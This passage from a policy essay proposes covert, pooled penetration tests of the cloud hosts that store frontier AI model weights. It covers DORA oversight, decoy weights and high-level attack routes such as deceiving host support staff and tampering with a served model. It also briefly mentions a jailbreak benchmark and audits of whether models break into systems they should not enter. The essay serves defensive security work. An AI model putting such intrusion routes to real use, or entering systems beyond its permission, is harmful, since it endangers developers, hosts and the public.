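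Habryka was right that the wording was unclear, and Anthropic repeated the same definition in February 2026 without saying whether it covers a host's staff. His claim about what a host's team could do is plausible, given the limits of confidential computing, but neither side published evidence from a data centre. His claim about Microsoft is weaker, because he inferred from the Foundry launch that its data centres held the weights.

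Version 3.4 of the policy has no specific rule about hosts, but its recommendations for models that automate research could affect them. Under those recommendations, companies bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If such a regime included Google, a developer could follow the recommendations without defending its weights against Google as a host. It would still have to defend them against an outsider who took over a Google employee's account.

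### How far DORA's overseers could look

Four of the main AI hosts, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, are already critical providers under DORA. But ESMA says that oversight aims to ensure the resilience of the services these companies "deliver to financial entities". Article 33 requires the Lead Overseer to concentrate on services that support critical or important functions, and to look at other services for financial firms where necessary.

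The overseers can therefore examine any system that banks and AI developers share. If the same identity service checks logins to a bank's payment database and to a developer's weight storage, examiners can ask about its signing keys and staff access because the bank relies on it. Carrying out their recommendations would also protect the weights.

Financial examiners can review a managed model service when a financial firm uses it. For example, if a bank uses Claude on Bedrock to check payments for fraud, examiners can ask how Amazon protects that service. They would have good reason to ask whether anyone could tamper with the weights, because a changed model might let fraudulent payments through. Theft of the weights would give them less reason for concern, since it would harm Anthropic and perhaps the public but would not disrupt the bank's service.

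A cluster that one developer uses only for training serves no bank, so the overseers would have little basis for inspecting it, wherever it is. They could still examine the shared systems that control it. They have no direct powers over SpaceX, CoreWeave, Lambda or Nscale, none of which is on the list of critical providers.

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the roughly $895 billion in computing commitments that Patience cites. The companies that DORA's overseers can question directly account for less than a third of the money, and only part of what they supply is connected with financial firms. But spending is a poor measure of where the weights are, and a single shared identity system could matter more than a whole training cluster.

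Newer hosts may need more scrutiny than the hyperscalers. The Atlantic Council (2026) warned in *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* that AI-focused clouds may lack the hyperscalers' mature security operations, and that a chip shortage may lead developers to put quick access ahead of security. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes a similar concern at Anthropic, whose attack surface grows as it adds providers of "uneven security maturity".

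Several hosts can also share a weakness. The Atlantic Council cites a flaw found in July 2025 in Nvidia's software for running containers, which affected customers whichever cloud they used. No organisation systematically checks whether a flaw in one cloud exists in the others. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the Microsoft intrusion, might also have investigated a major theft of weights, but the US government dissolved it in early 2025.

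### What only the companies can answer

Outsiders can identify most large hosts and find the size of many contracts and the developers' general lists of controls. The rest is inference. People use the regions where a service is sold to guess which data centres hold weights, and use their knowledge of ordinary data centres to guess what a host's staff could do.

Before anyone designs a test, the developer and each host should answer these questions in writing:

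1. At which sites do copies of the weights exist, including snapshots, backups and copies at former hosts?
2. Who operates the servers at each site, and who employs the technicians?
3. Who controls the encryption keys, and could the host use them without the developer's approval?
4. How many of the host's employees could reach a running server, remotely or in person, and which of them could do so without a second person's approval?
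5. Which chips there use confidential computing, and who checks the attestation?
6. What would the developer see in its own logs if one of those employees copied the weights?

The developer may be unable to answer the last question for a managed service, because the host keeps the logs. It should then ask the host to have one of its own administrators copy a harmless practice file and to show the developer the resulting log entries.

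## Arranging a comparable test for AI developers and their cloud hosts

A developer that has listed every copy of its weights still doesn't know whether a cloud host would notice someone stealing one. For banks with the same uncertainty about a provider, DORA specifies who may carry out a test attack, who monitors it and what the result counts for. AI has no comparable law, so developers and hosts would have to arrange most of a similar test by contract.

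### Proposals that come close

Nobody appears to have published a plan for a pooled covert attack on companies that host AI models. In the nearest proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts to use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover model theft and would look at computing hardware and management as well as software. Audits at the highest of four levels could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not feasible yet.

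A covert attack avoids part of that problem, because testers who copy a file from a host's storage don't have to trust the host's account of its defences. But the proposal is built around audits of developers, and a developer's auditor has no right to enter a host's systems.

Rival AI developers and their cloud hosts have also begun to write security standards together. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels. Its acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and the security chief of Fluidstack, an AI cloud company. The draft would give testers measurable requirements, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the model weights, so that a thief could not copy them quickly even if every other defence failed.

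The draft builds on a US government catalogue of security controls but for now leaves out the group that contains penetration testing. This is probably because the draft covers the slowest work first, such as building facilities and buying hardware. It says SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

In mid-2026, Anthropic announced that it was building a benchmark for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). A developer and three of its hosts can evidently work together on a narrower security problem, although a benchmark reveals far less about a host than an attack on its identity system would.

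The arrangement below borrows from these proposals and from DORA but is otherwise new. No developer, host or authority has adopted it.

### Translating the financial arrangement

| In finance | AI counterpart | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Financial entity that must test | Developer of a frontier model | Developers, but no law that makes them run a threat-led test |
| Critical or important function, such as payments | Keeping the weights secret and unaltered | Each developer decides which models need the most protection |
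| Third-party provider | Host | Partly the same companies; no authority designates them as critical to AI |
| Designated financial entity | A lead developer or, better, an independent referee | None |
| TLPT authority | A public body that approves the scope and follows the attack | None |
| Contract clause obliging the provider to take part | The same clause in a computing contract | No law requires it, and the contracts are mostly secret |
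| Attestation | A signed statement of what the testers attacked and how | None |

The biggest gap is the lack of an authority for such a test. The Atlantic Council names two public bodies that test AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom, but neither supervises cloud hosts.

The developers and the host could jointly appoint a private referee, such as an audit firm or a nonprofit, to do some of the authority's work. It could approve the scope, follow the attack and sign the final statement, but it could not compel anyone to take part or punish a host that ignored the findings.

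A developer can copy other parts of the financial rules into its own agreement with little change. For example, the European Commission requires testers to delete the passwords and keys they steal, remove any malware, and fit their tools with switches that disable them outside the agreed scope and dates.

Unlike financial entities under DORA, AI developers don't have to show that an individual test would harm outsiders before pooling their tests. They can pool whenever they and the host agree.

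### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank has to keep its service running, so much of its security work concerns recovery. If intruders damage its payment database, it can restore a backup. But an AI developer can't recall stolen model weights, and RAND says the thief gains the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

The time defenders take to notice an intruder is therefore the most important result of a test on an AI host. Suppose a thief copies a two-terabyte weight file at 50 megabits per second, slowly enough to blend in with other traffic. The copy would take about 89 hours. If the host cut the connection after 24 hours, the thief would have about 27% of the file, which probably wouldn't run as a working model. A bank that noticed an intruder on the fifth day might still be able to save its payment service, but an AI host would be too late by then because the thief would already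 have the whole file.

The pool would also be very small. Ten banks can discuss a common weakness without it being obvious whose it is, but if three developers learned that one of them had no alarm on its storage, the other two would each have only two companies to suspect. The developers also compete more directly than a German and a Maltese bank do, and a weakness in one company's protection could help a rival win a government contract.

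Some hosts also compete with the developers they host. Google, which develops Gemini, and SpaceX, which develops Grok, both host Claude. Amazon and Microsoft also have their own models. A host that takes part in a test learns how well a competitor protects its weights. It could then repair the storage for its own models before the competitor's, or use a finding as a reason to restrict the competitor's access to its data centres.

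Cloud hosts' stakes in AI developers complicate this further. Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic before it listed its shares, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. A host with a stake loses money if someone steals the developer's model, so it has a good reason to protect the model, but it also has a reason to keep an embarrassing test result quiet. If the developer's shares are publicly traded, a serious finding could count as inside information and prevent the host from trading them until the finding is public or no longer matters.

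These conflicts probably do less harm than they seem to. Anthropic is such a large customer of Google's cloud that Google has far more to lose from a theft at its data centres than it could gain from learning that Anthropic's alarms are slow. The conflicts are still a good reason to bar the host from choosing the testers and to keep anyone who works on the host's own models off the control team.

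Most of the companies and many of the machines are in the United States, where DORA has no force. US law makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, so the testers need written permission from every company whose systems they might touch. For a leased cluster, they may need it from the developer, the cloud company and the owner of the building.

Testers would also have less intelligence about attackers. Banks have decades of recorded attacks to learn from, while the public record contains few thefts of valuable model weights. The Commission's rules let a bank base at most one scenario on an imagined future threat. Because testers can't imitate attackers whose methods are unknown, a developer would probably need two or three such scenarios, and should be open about that.

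### Three ways to arrange it

A developer could test itself and include one of its hosts, several developers could pool a test at a host they share, or a public overseer could order a host to undergo a test.

| | Developer's own test | Pooled test at one host | Test ordered by an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach into the host's side | Whatever the host concedes to one customer | The shared identity system, staff and data centres, if the host agrees | As far as a statute allows |
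| Independence of the tester | Strong, as the developer pays and would suffer the theft | Depends on who chooses and pays | Strong, if the overseer chooses |
| Secrecy | The fewest people know | Rival developers know | Officials know as well |
| Duplication | One attack on the host per developer | One attack per host | One attack per host |
| Legal basis | Contract | Contract between several competitors | None yet |

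The developer's own test is the easiest to start, but the host may allow so little that the test covers only the customer's side. The Atlantic Council thinks the organisations building the most important AI systems "lack the ability to demand transparency" from the infrastructure they use. A developer that will soon need more chips from its host will not want to argue with it about access to support engineers.

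That is more true of a developer between contracts than of one about to sign. A host about to win an order worth tens of billions of dollars has a strong reason to accept a security clause. Newer AI clouds should be even easier to persuade, because one developer may provide a large share of their revenue. A small developer has no such leverage and would gain more from joining a pool.

A pooled test would examine the host's shared systems once, on behalf of everyone who depends on them. But developers may share less than banks do. One may rent plain clusters of Nvidia chips, another may use Google's own chips, and a third may only supply models for a managed service. If they share few systems, a pooled test will cover only those and miss the arrangements specific to each developer, where a thief would be most likely to get in.

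The shared systems are the part a single developer is least able to test, and they matter most if one break-in could expose several companies. Before forming a pool, the developers can ask the host whether the same identity service, key service or group of administrators protects all their weights. If they share none of these, they should test separately. Even in a pool, each developer needs its own test for the settings only it can change.

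If a host refuses to be tested, only an order from an overseer could compel it. No government body clearly has the power to give AI hosts such an order, and DORA's overseers lack it even for the providers that banks use. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, but that is a poor basis for a test attack on another company's data centre.

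US policy leans towards cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 calls on the federal government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" to harden information systems and protect intellectual property from theft, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to bring AI systems to SL5. Through such efforts, the government could supply skilled testers and intelligence about attackers, but it would need a new law to gain the power to order tests.

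Even with such a law, companies would have good reason to worry about what the overseer learned, because a government that collected reports on several hosts would hold instructions for stealing the leading models. Some of its own agencies might want the models, and foreign spies would want the reports. The law could limit the risk by letting the overseer approve the scope and read the results while the detailed attack steps stayed at the host. It should also keep the overseer separate from the intelligence agencies. Some risk would remain, which is a strong reason to try pooled tests by contract before giving a government this role.

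All three arrangements bring outsiders close to very valuable systems. RUSI (2026), a British defence research institute, provides a matrix of the security risks of different kinds of third-party access to frontier models. Testers who never handle real weights pose less risk than those who do, although they may still learn how to reach the weights.

### Four developers and four hosts

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that four developers each keep weights with three of four hosts.

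| Developer | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 | Host 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Testing each of the four hosts with each of the three developers that use it would take 12 tests. If the developers pooled their host tests and each tested its own side once, they would need four host tests and four developer-side tests, or eight in all. Each host would face one attack on its shared systems instead of three.

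Pooling reduces the amount of work by less than it reduces the number of tests. If each of the 12 separate tests had a 12-week attack phase, the attacks would take 144 weeks in total. If each of the four pooled attacks took 16 weeks and each of the four developer-side attacks took 12, the total would be 112 weeks, about 22% less.

The result also depends on how much the developers' hosts overlap. If each developer used only two of the four hosts, there would be eight pairs to test separately, and pooling would not reduce the number of tests because it would also take eight. If six developers each used three of the four hosts, pooling would reduce the number from 18 to 10.

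Actual hosting arrangements are less even than the example. Google and SpaceXAI run most of their own models on their own machines, so tests there don't need an outside host's consent. The best candidates for a pool are Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Testing each developer separately at each of the three hosts would take six tests. Pooling would take three shared tests of the hosts and two developer-side tests, saving only one. The stronger argument for a pool is therefore that two large customers together can test a host more deeply than either could alone.

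### One pooled test at Host 1

Developers A, B and C all use Host 1, which also develops a rival model. The test would follow the same stages as a bank's, with a 16-week attack.

**Hiring the testers.** The three developers pay an agreed fee in advance to the referee, who chooses the testers and pays them when they deliver the report, whatever they find. This avoids the conflict of interest in a bank pool, where the provider pays the testers. Host 1 signs an agreement that authorises the attack. It can reject a tester for a stated security reason but cannot nominate one.

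Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for companies to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Both ideas suit this test because few firms know AI infrastructure well, and those that do often work for the developers. For example, Axios describes Irregular as a testing lab that works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic. The other developers and the host should know about such ties before they agree on a tester, though the ties need not disqualify it.

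The testers try to steal a decoy, never the real weights. Each developer makes its decoy by slightly altering an open-weight model so that a stolen copy can be traced, and gives it the name and size of a plausible new model. The developer stores the decoy beside its real weights, with the same encryption, approval rules and alarms, and runs it on a few servers.

A file of random numbers could not answer requests, and an intruder or defender who saw it in a server's memory could tell it from real weights, though it would be simpler and would look the same once encrypted. A decoy in a separate, weakly guarded folder would be worse, because the testers would learn nothing about the defences around the real weights.

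The control team needs to choose carefully which model its decoy imitates. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on frontier companies' defences, argues that these companies' security is not properly matched to the most advanced models they use internally. A decoy that imitates an unreleased research model would therefore be more useful than one that imitates a model already on sale, because it would sit behind the defences that matter most.

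**The attacks.** The testers try three routes:

1. They deceive one of Host 1's support engineers, work their way to the identity system, and copy the decoys from storage.
2. They start with the badge and login of an ordinary data-centre technician, which the control team supplies as a leg-up, and try to read a decoy from a server's memory. To avoid breaking other customers' machines, they use a server set aside for the test in a live data hall.
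3. They try to change a decoy that Host 1 serves through its managed service, without anyone noticing the altered answers.

For every route, the report should give the time from the first intrusion to the first alarm and the amount of data that had left by then. A state agency would have far more time and people than the testers. Thiergart and colleagues define the attackers that SL5 must withstand as comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Over two years, that many people would put in at least 2,000 person-years, while three testers working for 16 weeks put in less than one. If the testers fail to copy a decoy, that is decent evidence that the defenses would stop ordinary criminals, but almost no evidence that they would stop a top-priority state operation. Giving the testers leg-ups narrows the gap in resources somewhat.

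**What each party learns.** The parties can divide the findings as a bank pool would. Host 1's engineers get the technical details, and all three developers get the results and repair dates. Each developer also learns what happened to its own decoy.

The common part of the report should not state how many decoys the testers copied. If they copied two of the three, the developer whose decoy was not copied would know that both rivals' decoys were, and each of the other developers would know that exactly one rival's decoy was copied. The referee can avoid this by describing the route in the common part and sending each developer its own result separately.

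Host 1's staff on the control team agree not to work on the host's own models for a year afterwards. The host may resist that term, but it loses little if it assigns people from its cloud security team.

**Stopping the attack.** Each developer can stop the attack on its own accounts. Host 1's senior contact and the referee can each stop the whole test, and both must agree before it resumes.

The defenders should also have more freedom to react than a bank's would. If they see a file leaving and cut the network connection, the control team should normally let them, as long as no other customer loses service. The lost computing time is expensive but replaceable. At the rate Anthropic pays SpaceX, losing all of that capacity for an hour would cost about $1.7 million, far less than the value of a frontier model.

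The host's contact checks alarms against the testers' live log, as in a bank pool, but should stop the test if an alarm is still unexplained after ten minutes. That leaves little time to explain an alarm, but a thief could copy 75 gigabytes in ten minutes at one gigabit per second.

The referee signs a short final statement that records the dates, the systems attacked, the leg-ups used and the routes the testers could not try. Like a bank's attestation, it is not a security certificate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings carry conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. That would work here too, and the statement could lapse if, for example, Host 1 replaces its identity system or starts using a new kind of chip for the weights.

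### What present rules already require

| Rule | Does it bind the host? | Does it require an attack on live systems? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the security chapter of its code of practice | Only as a developer of its own models | It calls for red-team exercises where the risk warrants them, but not for a covert attack on a host |
| California's SB 53 | Only if it has trained a frontier model itself | No |
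| White House accord | Google and SpaceX signed, Amazon and Microsoft did not; it is voluntary for all | No |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such a test. It obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty stays with the developer even if another company owns the data centre, so the developer has a good argument when it asks the host for a test.

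Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice. Its safety and security chapter calls for a register of every place that holds unreleased weights and for protection against insiders. It also calls for outside security reviews and frequent red-team exercises where the risk warrants them. Amazon and Microsoft have signed the code, but as developers of their own models, so the code gives Anthropic no right to test them as hosts.

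A developer that follows the code could still leave its hosts out of the exercises. An example framework by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists independent external assessors under monitoring after release, separately from security mitigations. A company that mentions "external assessors" in its framework may therefore mean people who evaluate the model, so readers would need to check whether anyone outside the company tests the security of its weights.

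California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law lets developers choose the method, but a developer that wrote regular tests of its hosts into its framework would have to carry them out or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It could later drop that commitment if it published the change and its reasons.

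The White House accord has the nearest deadline but the least to do with cloud hosts. Its signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders did not sign, although they attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord.

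The auditors will mainly examine how models behave. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes controls on models' dangerous capabilities, on their alignment, and on whether they break into systems they should not enter. An outside auditor then assesses whether the controls work. None of the controls described concerns a thief who enters through a cloud host. The companies could also meet their deadline before an auditor has examined anything, because they have promised only to hire auditors by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

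The accord may matter more later, because its text leaves open turning the steps into "laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If legislators do so, they should extend the outside checks to the companies that store the weights. Otherwise Google's auditor would examine Gemini, but nobody would examine how Google protects Claude.

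### Competition law

Developers that plan a test together are competitors talking in private, so their lawyers will worry about antitrust law. The main risk is that the developers will discuss or agree on other matters, such as the prices they pay for chips, their release dates, or a joint decision to stop buying from a host that did badly. The test itself is unlikely to be a problem, since the US competition authorities stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information should not raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 US law gives companies antitrust protection when they share signs of an attack, but the Atlantic Council reported that it had lapsed and that Congress had extended it only through September 2026. Even if Congress has renewed it since, it covers shared warnings more clearly than a jointly purchased test. The developers can reduce the risk by sending all confidential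 information to the referee, having a lawyer attend their joint meetings, and deciding separately how to respond to the host's results. If the plan still looks doubtful, they can ask the authorities for guidance before they start.

### Where a developer could begin

A developer can take all of these steps under present law, and the early ones are useful even if no pool ever forms.

1. **Put the test into the contract.** The best moment is just before the developer buys more capacity or renews an agreement. The host should agree to tests that include its staff and its identity system, to decoys in its storage, and to a date for reporting its repairs. The contract should also let the developer share findings about the host with a referee and with other customers in a pool, since an ordinary confidentiality clause may forbid this. If either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, as Anthropic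 and SpaceX soon can, the host should promise to complete any test already under way, because a 16-week attack would outlast the notice period.
2. **Widen the outside auditor's task.** A developer that is hiring an auditor under the accord can ask it to check who at each host could reach the weights. The auditor won't attack anything, but it may find that the developer has no log of the host's access.
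3. **Place a decoy and copy it openly.** This extends the practice-file check for managed services to any host, and shows whether the developer's own alarms go off. It takes a day or two and needs no outside testers. If nothing happens, the developer should fix the alarms before it pays for a covert attack.
4. **Test the developer's own side.** The testers begin with a login like the one an intruder at the host might have. The developer learns how far such an intruder could get and how soon its own staff would notice.
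5. **Run a covert test with one host.** The developer should start with the host that holds its most capable unreleased model, unless a newer host with weaker defences holds a copy of the same model. A thief needs only one copy and will look for the easiest one to take.
6. **Invite a second developer.** Two are enough for a pool. They need a shared host, a referee they both trust, and proof that the same systems protect both companies' weights.
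7. **Make the commitment public.** Once a test has worked, the developer can add regular tests of its hosts to its SB 53 framework. Promising them earlier would be risky, because a host that refused to take part could put the developer in breach of its own framework.
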